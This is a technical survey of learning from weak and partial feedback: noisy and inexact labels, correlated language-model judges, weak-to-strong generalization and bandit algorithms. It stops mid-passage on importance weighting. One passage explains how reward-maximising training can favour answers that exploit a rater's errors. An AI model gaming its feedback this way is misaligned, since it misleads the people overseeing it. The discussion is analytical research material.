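# Learning from weak and partial feedback: bandits, reinforcement learning and human preferences

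## What a learner is told: labels, scores, comparisons and outcomes

Machine learning means building programs that improve from data, for tasks whose rules are hard to write down. In supervised learning, its most familiar form, the learner receives inputs, each with its correct output (its label), and searches for a rule that predicts the output for new inputs. Many tasks do not come with correct outputs. Very few people can play master-level chess or run a national power grid efficiently, but people can score an attempt at either, as Barto and Dietterich point out in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*. Researchers study how to learn from such weaker feedback under several names, including bandit problems, reinforcement learning and learning from human preferences. Web portals use these methods to find out which items interest a visitor, and developers use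 them to train the language models behind chat assistants.

People sometimes choose poorer feedback because it is faster to give. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a person can answer "Is this an image of a horse?" much faster than they can pick the right category from a long list. In other cases no better feedback is available. The paper's other example is a trial of medicines against an unknown virus, where each patient responds to exactly one drug. The doctors give a patient one drug and find out whether it worked. If it didn't, they don't know which of the others would have.

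### Five kinds of feedback on one question

Take a system that answers questions and can give any of $K$ answers. A user asks which planet has the hottest surface. There are eight planets, so $K = 8$, and the right answer is Venus. (For a system that writes free text, $K$ is the number of possible texts, which is far too many to list.)

The system's trainers might supply the correct answer, "Venus". That determines the score of all eight planets, 1 for Venus and 0 for the others. This is full feedback, meaning that the learner receives enough information to score every possible answer.

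A learner may be given weak labels, which are noisy, imprecise or missing. Asked to name the hottest planet, one annotator might write "Mercury" because it is nearest the Sun, although the answer is Venus. Another might write only "one of the inner planets", and a third might skip the question.

A third possibility is a score for the answer the system gave. If it answers "Mars" and a rater marks that wrong, seven candidates remain. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", which pays out only on the lever the gambler pulled. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, describe an image-labeling version with more than 10,000 possible labels, in which a human rater sees the image and the system's guess and judges only whether the guess is correct.

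When answers are scored simply as right or wrong, a system can stop searching once its answer, say "Venus", is marked right, but a system that receives 0.7 out of 1 for a written explanation can't stop, because another explanation might earn 0.9. Barto and Dietterich contrast this with looking up a name in a telephone directory, where the reader recognises the name on sight, whereas nobody can tell which of two options is better without examining both.

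The rater might also compare two answers and say which is better, without scoring either. This doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is, and it covers only one of the 28 possible pairs among eight answers. If the two answers are "Mercury" and "Mars", the rater still has to choose one, and the learner gets no information about "Venus" from the choice.

Last, the feedback might arrive only at the end. Suppose the user asks ten questions and then rates the whole conversation three stars out of five. A complete run of a task like this is called an episode, and the rating is an outcome score, a single score for the whole episode. With eight possible answers at each turn, the system could have produced more than a billion different sequences of answers, and it has a score for only one of them. If the user rated every reply instead, each rating would be a step score, and these scores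 would show where the conversation went wrong.

### Policies, reward, regret and sample complexity

To compare these kinds of feedback, researchers need a common way to measure what each one requires. A learner tries to improve its policy, which is a rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each situation. In the example, the situation is the question and the action is the answer. The reward is the number that scores an action or a sequence of actions.

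Regret is the total reward lost compared with the best fixed policy in a given set. Write $x_t$ for the question in round $t$, $a_t$ for the answer the learner gave, $r_t(a)$ for the reward that answer $a$ would have earned in that round, and $\Pi$ for the set of policies. Over $T$ rounds,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi(x_t)) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

If the best policy in the set would have answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the learner answered 820 correctly, the learner's regret is 80. The 100 questions that the best policy would have got wrong do not count against the learner. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues, 2010) uses this definition and notes that other authors call policies "experts" or "hypotheses", actions "arms", and the whole set-up a "partial-label" or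 "contextual bandit" problem.

Analysts use regret to evaluate a learner, but the learner usually can't calculate it, because the formula includes rewards for answers the learner never gave. Barto and Dietterich point out that in the simplest case, a search for one best action, the learner could measure its loss only if it already knew the best action, and then it would not need to measure anything.

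Sample complexity is the number of examples or episodes that a learner needs to get within a given error of the best policy. For single questions, Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, define it through two tolerances, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. It is the smallest number of examples from which some learning algorithm can produce a policy $\hat\pi$ such that, however nature generates the questions and answers,

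$$\Pr\Big[\,\mathrm{err}(\hat\pi) > \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathrm{err}(\pi) + \epsilon\,\Big] \le \delta,$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh question. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the final policy may be at most five percentage points worse than the best in the set, and training may miss that target at most one time in a hundred.

A doctor who treats patients while still learning which drug works has reason to care about regret, because every bad guess affects a patient. A company that trains a system in private and releases only the finished policy will care more about sample complexity, which doesn't count mistakes made during training.

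### Weak is not the same as partial

It is easy to file everything short of the correct answer under "limited feedback", and doing so hides a difference that matters for almost every result in the field. A weak label is poor whatever the learner did. The annotator wrote "Mercury" before any system trained on the data, and every system that trains on it inherits the same mistake. Partial feedback depends on what the learner did and leaves out how the alternatives would have scored. The rater may be infallible, and a system that answered "Mars" will still come away knowing less than one that answered "Venus". Either defect can occur without the other:

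| | Feedback covers all eight planets | Feedback covers only the system's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable source** | An astronomer supplies "Venus" | An astronomer marks "Mars" wrong |
| **Unreliable source** | An annotator supplies "Mercury" | An annotator marks "Mercury" right |

When feedback is partial, the learner shapes its own data. In supervised learning, as Barto and Dietterich put it, the examples come from a fixed probability distribution, whereas a reinforcement learner chooses which points to try. It therefore has a reason to explore, that is, to choose an action for what it will reveal and not only for its expected reward.

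The remedies also differ. A majority vote among several annotators can correct individual mistakes if those mistakes are independent, but better annotators won't reveal the score of an answer that the system never tried. Nor will trying all eight planets teach a system that the answer is Venus if the rater is convinced that it is Mercury. More capable learners have the same problem. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an essay on the website Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a system that learns to reproduce human labels of which scenes contain people. He expects more sophisticated versions to converge on the human's labels, and he advises against assuming that they will judge correctly where the human would err.

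Feedback is harder to classify as weak or partial when the rater's error rate depends on the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a rater marks answers right or wrong and errs on 5% of familiar answers and 30% of unusual ones.

Each single judgement is a weak label. Any system that submitted the same unusual answer would have had the same 30% chance of a wrong verdict. But the number of wrong verdicts in the training data depends on the policy. If the system gives unusual answers to 10% of the questions, 7.5% of the verdicts are wrong. If it later gives them to 60%, 20% are wrong, although the rater has not changed. An audit of the rater early in training would therefore have been accurate at the time but misleading a month later. The distinction still holds if we separate the rater's error rate on a given answer from the mix of answers, which the learner determines.

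The two defects also make each other worse. When the system does not know the right answer, a familiar wrong answer receives an average reward of 0.05 and an unusual wrong answer receives 0.30. Training that raises reward therefore favours the unusual wrong answer and shifts the data towards the kind of answer the rater judges least accurately. Unusual right answers receive an average of only 0.70, compared with 0.95 for familiar right ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the exploitation of errors in human judgement among the disputed risks of the method. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute, names limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as possible sources of such errors.

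When people teach a machine by praise and criticism, their feedback can depend on how well the learner already performs. Earlier methods had mostly assumed that a teacher judges an action against the behaviour they want to teach, regardless of how the learner currently behaves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found that this assumption is false. A teacher may praise a mediocre answer from a beginner and criticise the same answer once the learner usually does better. Their algorithm therefore treats feedback as an estimate of how much better or worse an action was than the learner's current policy. Because the feedback on a given answer can change as the learner does, it has no fixed error rate. It is still informative about improvement, and misleads only a learner that treats it as a measure of quality.

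### Why judgements of a model's own answers do not keep

For AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want, the most practical consequence of this concerns the reuse of feedback. In image classification, researchers label a collection of pictures once and then train any number of models on it. In *Efficient feedback*, another essay on Arbital, Christiano asks what happens when researchers apply the same approach to a question-answering system.

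The trainers could build a database of questions with human answers, which any later model could use. Christiano finds this unsatisfactory because every answer unlike the human one scores zero, however good it is, so most of the structure of the task is lost. (A single example answer to an open question is, in the terms above, closer to an imprecise label than to full feedback.) The system also learns to answer as a person would, rather than in whatever way it can. It will not learn to outdo its human reviewers on subjects that are easy for it, or to give a plain but incomplete answer when it has no good one. Long conversations will also include situations that are rare in the database, such as a user explaining in detail what kind of mistake the system keeps making.

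The alternative is to let the system answer and have people score its answers. This meets all three objections but loses the reusability, because the scores apply only to the answers that were judged. A different model gives different answers, and so does the same model after more training, so people have to keep judging, perhaps many times while training a single model.

This argument depends heavily on the size of $K$. When the possible answers are the eight planets, eight verdicts on a question would serve every future model. With free text, two models will rarely write the same paragraph, and a verdict on one paragraph applies to another only as far as something can generalise between them. Christiano's second condition does not need a large $K$, because where a system's actions change what happens next, different systems face different situations and need different data.

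The expense matters to him because he thinks that more human interaction during training tends to be better for keeping AI systems under control, and several of the approaches he considers promising need a lot of it. If human judgement is expensive, developers will lean towards methods that use less of it, and researchers will struggle even to run experiments on methods that need more.

The essay reports no experiments, but later practice largely supports its argument. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes training on a fixed set of previously collected preferences from training in which people supply more preferences as the model improves. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a loop of the second kind. The model writes two responses to each of 64 prompts, a simulated human rater chooses between the two, and the algorithm adjusts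 the model. The adjusted model then writes the responses for the next 64 judgements. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes large, high-quality preference data as expensive and slow to collect.

Old judgements can still be useful, however. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict human judgements and then use it to score outputs in place of people. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces one failure of reward models to the drift that Christiano described. The reward model learns from the starting policy's outputs but then has to score those of a policy that moves steadily further from it. Periodically retraining the reward model on the same judgements, with more weight on those most relevant to the current policy, clearly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, so Christiano's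 claim that feedback is specific to one model is better read as a matter of degree. The method requires knowing how probable each old output was under the policy that generated it.

### In what sense is this harder?

Researchers generally agree that scores are harder to learn from than correct answers. Barto and Dietterich explain that a supervised task can be turned into a reinforcement learning task, by withholding the correct answers and rewarding the learner when its errors are small, but there is no general way to do the reverse. This argument shows that reinforcement learning is the harder problem, but not how much harder it is.

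A system that guesses at random among $K$ answers is right about once in $K$ tries, so, as Hanneke and colleagues explain, it needs about $K$ rounds of right-or-wrong feedback to obtain what one labelled example would have given it. This first estimate gives eight times the data for planets and more than 10,000 times for the image labels of Erez and colleagues, but it does not always hold. In *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found that when some policy in the set is perfect, the worst-case increase in data from bandit feedback is a factor proportional to $K$. When no policy need be perfect, which sounds like the harder problem, that factor shrinks to a constant as the required accuracy rises.

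Learning can also be harder because the feedback doesn't contain the answer, however much of it the learner receives. A system that never answers "Venus" will not discover that answer's score in a million rounds, and a rater who believes the answer is Mercury will keep misleading even a system that tries everything. The question is therefore when weak and partial feedback multiplies the data a learner needs, and by what factor, and when it leaves something the learner cannot find out at all.

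## Weak labels: noisy, imprecise or missing answers

The three annotators who struggled with the hottest planet each produced a different kind of weak label. "Mercury" is inaccurate. "One of the inner planets" is inexact, meaning it is true but leaves several answers open. The skipped question leaves the data incomplete. Researchers commonly use these three categories, following Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*. A learner usually improves with more correct labels, but *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* notes that more weakly labelled data can make it worse. This depends largely on whether the defects are random.

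An inexact label is often a candidate set, a list that contains the right answer. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, call learning from such lists "partial-label learning", which differs from the "partial-label" set-up in bandit problems. Several lists together can identify the answer. For example, Venus is the only planet that appears in all three lists of inner planets, planets without moons and planets with thick atmospheres. But if every list that includes Venus also includes Mercury, no number of lists can tell the two apart.

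An annotator can also give a complementary label, which names a wrong answer, such as "not Jupiter". This carries the same information as a rater's verdict that the guess "Jupiter" is wrong, except that the learner had no part in choosing Jupiter. Learning from such labels requires an assumption about how annotators pick the answer they exclude. Many methods assume a random choice among the wrong answers. Real annotators may prefer to exclude the obvious ones, so that no label ever rules out a less obvious one such as Mercury. Wang and colleagues developed a method that relies on a weaker assumption. They also found that inconsistent experiments had led researchers to underrate older and simpler algorithms for candidate sets, so readers should treat reported progress in this area with some caution.

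When questions or episodes go unlabelled at random, the learner only ends up with a smaller labelled data set. But annotators tend to skip the hard questions, and the harm from this varies. Hase's *Scalable Reward Learning* reports experiments in which a language model trained only on easy questions usually improved 70% to 100% as much as it would have from training on hard ones. In the chess experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), models trained on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones but did worse on the hardest than before training.

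### What random errors cost

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a picture shows a horse, and write the correct label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose that an annotator flips each label with probability $\rho$, whatever the picture. The average value of the noisy label $\tilde y$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y \mid y] = (1-\rho)\,y + \rho\,(-y) = (1-2\rho)\,y.$$

The noise multiplies the signal by $1-2\rho$, so a comparison needs about $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many labels. Suppose that, on the pictures where two policies disagree, the better one is right 55% of the time and the other 45%. With $n$ labels on those pictures, chance moves the measured gap by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the gap of 0.10 is twice the chance variation when $n = 400$. If the annotator flips 30% of the labels, the gap falls to 0.04 while the chance variation stays about the same, and it takes 2,500 labels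 for the gap to be twice the chance variation again.

| Share of labels flipped | Measured gap | Data needed, relative to clean labels | Labels in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 1 | 400 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 1.56 | 625 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 6.25 | 2,500 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100 | 40,000 |

At 50% noise, the labels contain no information. The formula describes close comparisons. Where a few clean labels would be enough, noise increases the number needed by a larger factor. For example, one correct label answers a yes-or-no question, but with 30% noise it takes about 30 independent labels to be 99% sure of the answer.

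Flips at an equal rate at least preserve the ranking of policies, because a policy that is right with probability $p$ agrees with the noisy labels with probability $\rho + (1-2\rho)p$, which rises with $p$. The ranking can change when the errors depend on the true answer. Suppose that half the pictures show horses, and that the annotator misses 40% of the horses but never reports a horse that isn't there. Policy A misses 20% of the horses and makes no other mistakes, so it is right 90% of the time. Policy B finds every horse but mistakes 10% of the other pictures for horses, so it is right 95% of the time. If the annotator's misses are unrelated to A's, A agrees with 78% of the labels and B with only 75%, and more data will not reverse the order.

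Anyone who knows the 40% figure can correct for it. The annotator labelled only 60% of the horses as horses, so dividing each policy's count of labelled horses by 0.6 estimates the true number it found, and B comes out ahead again. An annotator's error rates are difficult to learn when nobody has the true answers.

### Estimating reliability without the answers

If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

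$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

So a majority vote raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. Votes work less well when annotators differ in skill. With one annotator who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. It would be better to use only the best annotator's labels, but that requires knowing which annotator is best.

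Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for medical records, where several measurements of a patient may conflict and the true value is unknown. Their model has a table for each observer, listing the probability of each possible answer given each possible truth. In the planet example, one entry in an annotator's table would be the probability of writing "Mercury" when the truth is Venus. An analyst can start by provisionally treating the majority answers as true and filling in each table by comparing the annotator's answers with them. The analyst then uses the tables to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and updates the tables from the new probabilities. These two steps are repeated until the numbers stop changing appreciably.

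Weak labels can also come from programs. In *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), experts write labelling functions, short programs that each label part of the data and abstain on the rest. For a spam filter, *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022) suggests one function that returns "spam" if an email contains a link and another that returns "not spam" if the sender is in the user's contact list, though each is a poor filter on its own.

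Data programming estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, showed how to do this with a short calculation. Let $\lambda_i$ be the label, $+1$ or $-1$, from source $i$, and let $a_i$ be the probability that the source is right minus the probability that it is wrong. This is the same quantity as $1-2\rho$ above. If the sources err independently given the true answer, the average of $\lambda_i\lambda_j$ is $a_i a_j$, and anyone can measure that average without knowing a single true label. Three sources give three such products, which is enough to solve for each accuracy:

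$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}}.$$

Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 66% of examples, sources 1 and 3 on 58%, and sources 2 and 3 on 54%. Subtracting the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. The formula then gives $a_1 = 0.8$, so source 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 70% for source 2 and 60% for source 3. Sources that were right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time would produce the same agreement rates, so we also have to assume that the sources are on the whole better than chance.

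The estimated accuracies turn the conflicting votes into probabilities, and the final model trains on those. An email with an 80% chance of being spam counts as 0.8 of a spam email and 0.2 of a legitimate one. Ratner and colleagues proved that, if their model of the sources is correct, the error falls with the number of unlabelled examples at the same rate as it would with hand-labelled ones. Halving the error takes about four times the data either way, but unlabelled emails are easy to collect. On a set of medical, text and image tasks, models trained with their software, Snorkel (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), came within 3.6% on average of models trained on large hand-labelled collections.

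### Errors that the sources share

All of this depends on the sources making their mistakes independently. If the three annotators who are each right 70% of the time always err on the same questions, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time, and adding a thousand more like them would not help. The estimate of their accuracy fails too, because they agree on every question, so all three products equal 1 and the formula gives 100%. Agreement among the sources does not show whether their errors are independent or shared.

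*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a general reason. If we add any quantity to the truth and subtract it from every source's error, the labels do not change. For example, if every forecaster's estimate of tomorrow's temperature is five degrees too high, the data are the same as if the forecasters were accurate and tomorrow were five degrees warmer. Disagreements show how the sources differ, but not the error they have in common. If an expert declares that two labelling functions are related, the model can allow for it, but this does not help with a mistake that all the sources share, such as that of raters who cannot see what a system did.

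Language models that grade other models' work share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For 1,000 such questions, the study took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli summarised the overlap with a standard formula for the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth when their errors have average correlation $\phi$:

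$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

With $k = 9$ and $\phi = 0.391$, this gives 2.18. Even unlimited judges with this correlation would be equal to only $1/\phi$, or about 2.6, independent votes. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote, at 70.7%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, but that is only a small part of the explanation. On questions where at least 80% of the people gave the same answer, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. By a rougher estimate, ten people answering the same questions were worth four to six votes. Using models from different companies hardly helped, since the most strongly correlated pairs came from different companies.

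Only information from outside the group, such as a set of verified labels, can expose a shared error. This set may not need to be large. Li and Cai calculated how many verified labels are needed to decide how much weight a model should give each of the $m$ sources it learns from. In their setting, the number depends on at most $m-1$ unknown quantities, however large the model is.

### When a student outperforms its teacher

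A model trained on labels from a single source has no other votes to count, but it can still average out some of that source's errors, because it looks for one rule that fits thousands of labels at once. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, studied how far this can go. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small language model to stand in for the people. They trained the small model (the teacher) on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels. For comparison, they trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered,

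$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

In one image-recognition test, the teacher's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's was 64.2% and the ceiling model's was 74.9%. The student therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling model, or about 42%.

The students nearly always beat their teachers, which Burns and colleagues called weak-to-strong generalization. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest teachers, but above 40% when the teacher was nearly as large as the student. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confident predictions, including those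 that contradicted the teacher. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, although no method they tried worked on every task.

The most informative experiments kept the teacher's accuracy fixed and changed the pattern of its mistakes. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. When they built a teacher that the student could reproduce exactly, the student copied it, mistakes included, and hardly improved on it. In an extreme version, they added the teacher's label to each question, so the student only had to repeat it, and the average gap recovered fell to 0.2%. These results suggest that an error acts as random noise if the student can't learn a rule that predicts it. If the student can learn the rule, the error behaves like one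 shared by many annotators.

Li and Cai state this as an equation, for students that are linear models judged by their squared error. Split the teacher's error into a part that the student is able to represent, with squared size $E_{\text{in}}$, and a part that it is not, with squared size $E_{\text{out}}$. In the simplest case the student absorbs the first part completely and filters out the second. It also makes some error $A$ that it would make even with perfect labels. Therefore

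$$\text{teacher's error} = E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{student's error} = E_{\text{in}} + A,$$

and the student beats the teacher exactly when $E_{\text{out}} > A$. They give an example in which the teachers' average error is 5 in both of two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. (An error of 5 that splits into 4 and 1, with $A = 2$, produces these figures.) The most accurate teacher is therefore not always the best one to learn from. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, likewise tie the student's expected gain to how far it ends up from its teacher, without requiring a linear student.

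The student's gain over the teacher can be large under favourable conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a simple type of neural network in which the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.1 would produce a student with an error near 0.01.

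The student doesn't have to be the more capable model to outperform the teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), both are the same kind of linear model, trained by the same rule. The student can still do better if it is trained on a limited number of the teacher's labels, because these are too few for it to reproduce the teacher exactly. With enough labels, it would become a copy of the teacher.

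Longer training can have the same effect as more labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found that, with plentiful data, a student corrects its teacher's labels early in training but may lose the benefit later. Burns and colleagues had seen the same pattern in language models. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels.

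Some failures persist however much data there is. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of classifying pictures of cows, usually in pastures, and camels, usually in deserts. A weak teacher may rely partly on the background. In their theoretical model, a student with enough labels always does better than its teacher if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the pictures it labels for the student. If the proportions differ, the student may not do better even with unlimited labels. In their experiments, retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident improved the results.

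It is unclear how well any of this carries over to human teachers. Burns and colleagues found, encouragingly, that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. But they caution that future models may be far better at imitating people than their students were at imitating small models, which fits Christiano's expectation that more sophisticated systems will converge on the human's labels. The students had also been trained on human text about many of the test subjects, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out.

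In the later *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a test of chatbot preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%, with small models as teacher and student. Another of the agents' methods, which resembles Dawid and Skene's, recovered 78%. It estimates how the teacher's error rate varies from example to example and combines the teacher's labels with the student's own initial judgement. When Wen and colleagues applied it to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, on data used for real products, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's own judgement.

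The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a score calculated from the correct labels. This help would not be available in the original problem. If humans can't check a system's answers, its developers have no correct labels to help them choose among methods.

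## Bandit feedback: learning only about the option chosen

Now suppose every score is accurate, but the learner sees only the score of the action it took. The simplest problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks one of $K$ actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each action has a fixed average reward that the learner doesn't know. A clinic with two drugs for the same illness faces this problem if drug A cures 60% of patients, drug B cures 50%, and nobody knows which is better. The better of the two fixed policies is "always give A", so each patient who gets drug B adds 0.1 to the expected regret.

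In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation, such as the patient's age and symptoms, before it chooses, and the best action may depend on the situation. The system that guesses planets is a contextual bandit whose situations are the users' questions. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) traces the field to work by Thompson in 1933. Hanneke and colleagues credit Michael Woodroofe with the first paper on the contextual version, in 1979.

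### Why a learner has to explore

The clinic could use the greedy algorithm, which tries each drug once and from then on gives whichever has the higher cure rate so far. Drug A fails on its first patient with probability 0.4, and drug B cures its first patient with probability 0.5, so both happen in $0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$ of runs. In those runs, the clinic never gives drug A again, because drug A's observed cure rate stays at zero and drug B's first cure keeps its rate above zero.

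In another 20% of runs, both drugs fail at first. If the clinic then tosses a coin to choose each patient's drug until one works, it settles permanently on that drug, which is drug B in 5 cases out of 11. In total, the clinic settles on the worse drug in at least 29% of runs. Over a million patients, this loses about 29,000 cures on average, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of patients.

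The clinic's estimate of drug B becomes very accurate in these runs, but its estimate of drug A stays at zero because the clinic has stopped collecting the data that would correct it. A greedy learner keeps choosing an action it has overrated, so it soon corrects that estimate, but it may never correct its estimate of an action it has underrated.

With full feedback the same strategy works well. If the clinic could see how both drugs would have worked on every patient, the chance that drug B still looked better after 1,000 patients would be a few in a million. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out, the greedy algorithm would then be a case of empirical risk minimisation, the standard supervised learning method of picking whatever fits the data best.

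More trials at the start reduce the risk that a greedy learner fails, but do not remove it. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reviews proofs that greedy learners can fail with substantial probability even after many initial samples of each action, and describes such failures as typical in multi-armed bandits.

*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) notes that greedy learners can still do well when there are many actions. If a clinic with hundreds of drugs wrongly abandons the best one, it may well move on to another that is nearly as good. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) works out when the greedy algorithm succeeds or fails in the long run. The algorithm succeeds, for example, when two actions have average rewards that add up to a known number. If the clinic knew that the cure rates of drugs A and B add up to 110%, giving drug B alone would eventually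 show that drug A is better. But the paper also proves that almost any reasonable algorithm would succeed in such cases, so they are not much of an argument for being greedy. Large-scale experiments have given mixed results on whether exploration is worthwhile in practice.

### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

The simplest way to explore is to occasionally pick an action at random. A clinic that does this for 5% of its patients won't settle permanently on the worse drug, but it will keep giving drug B to 2.5% of all patients long after it's clear that drug B is worse. If the clinic explores less over time, on a suitable schedule, its regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. To do better, the learner has to use its past results to choose what to explore.

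The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, does this by adding a bonus to the score of any action with few trials. After trying each action once, it calculates for every action $a$

$$\mathrm{UCB}_a = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{N_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average reward that $a$ has earned so far and $N_a$ is the number of times the learner has chosen it. The learner picks the action with the highest value, updates that action's average and count, and repeats.

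In the unlucky run where drug A failed and drug B worked, with $T$ equal to a million, the bonus after one trial is 5.26. Drug A therefore scores 5.26 and drug B scores 6.26, so the next patient gets drug B. Drug B's bonus then falls to 3.72, so even if the drug works again it scores only 4.72, and the clinic goes back to drug A, which the greedy clinic would never do.

*Bandit theory, part I* (2016), a post on a Princeton blog, shows why the algorithm doesn't waste many trials on drug B. The bonus is large enough that, with high probability, each drug's true cure rate always lies within one bonus of its observed rate. Drug A's score is then at least 0.6, and drug B's is at most 0.5 plus two bonuses. The clinic gives drug B only when drug B has the higher score, which requires

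$$2\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{N_B}} \ge 0.1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N_B \le \frac{8 \ln T}{0.1^2}.$$

For a million patients this is about 11,000, or 1.1% of them, at a cost of about 1,100 cures.

If the two cure rates were closer, the clinic would need more patients to tell the drugs apart, but each mistake would do less harm. With a gap of 0.001, the clinic might never find out which drug is better, and giving the worse one to all million patients would mean 1,000 fewer cures. The worst gap is about 0.01, where the loss could reach roughly 10,000 cures. In general, the worst-case regret of UCB with two actions grows as $\sqrt{T \log T}$.

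Thompson sampling explores at random, and explores more when the learner is more uncertain. For each drug, the clinic keeps a probability distribution over its possible cure rates, which at first treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For each patient, the clinic draws one rate from each distribution and gives the drug with the higher draw. It then updates that drug's distribution with the result. By Bayes' rule, after $s$ cures and $f$ failures with a drug, the probability density at a cure rate of $\mu$ is proportional to $\mu^s(1-\mu)^f$.

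In the unlucky run, this gives the next patient a one-in-six chance of getting drug A. If the clinic keeps giving drug B, the distribution for B narrows around 50% while A's stays wide, and the chance of getting drug A rises to about one in four. Sooner or later the clinic tries drug A again. At every step, the clinic picks each drug with a probability equal to the chance that it is the better one, given the clinic's starting assumptions and the results so far.

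### Importance weighting

A learner in a contextual bandit may have millions of policies to compare, too many to try one at a time. Importance weighting lets it use every round to evaluate all of them, provided that it chooses actions at random with known probabilities.

Suppose that in some round the learner picks action $a$ with probability $p(a)$, and that $a$ would earn $r(a)$. The learner estimates the reward of every action, chosen or not, as

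$$\hat r(a) = \begin{cases} r(a)/p(a) & \text{if it picked } a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The estimate for any single round is usually far off. An action worth 1 that the learner picks 10% of the time gets an estimate of 10 in one round out of ten and 0 in the others. But these average to 1, and the same is true for any action with a positive probability:

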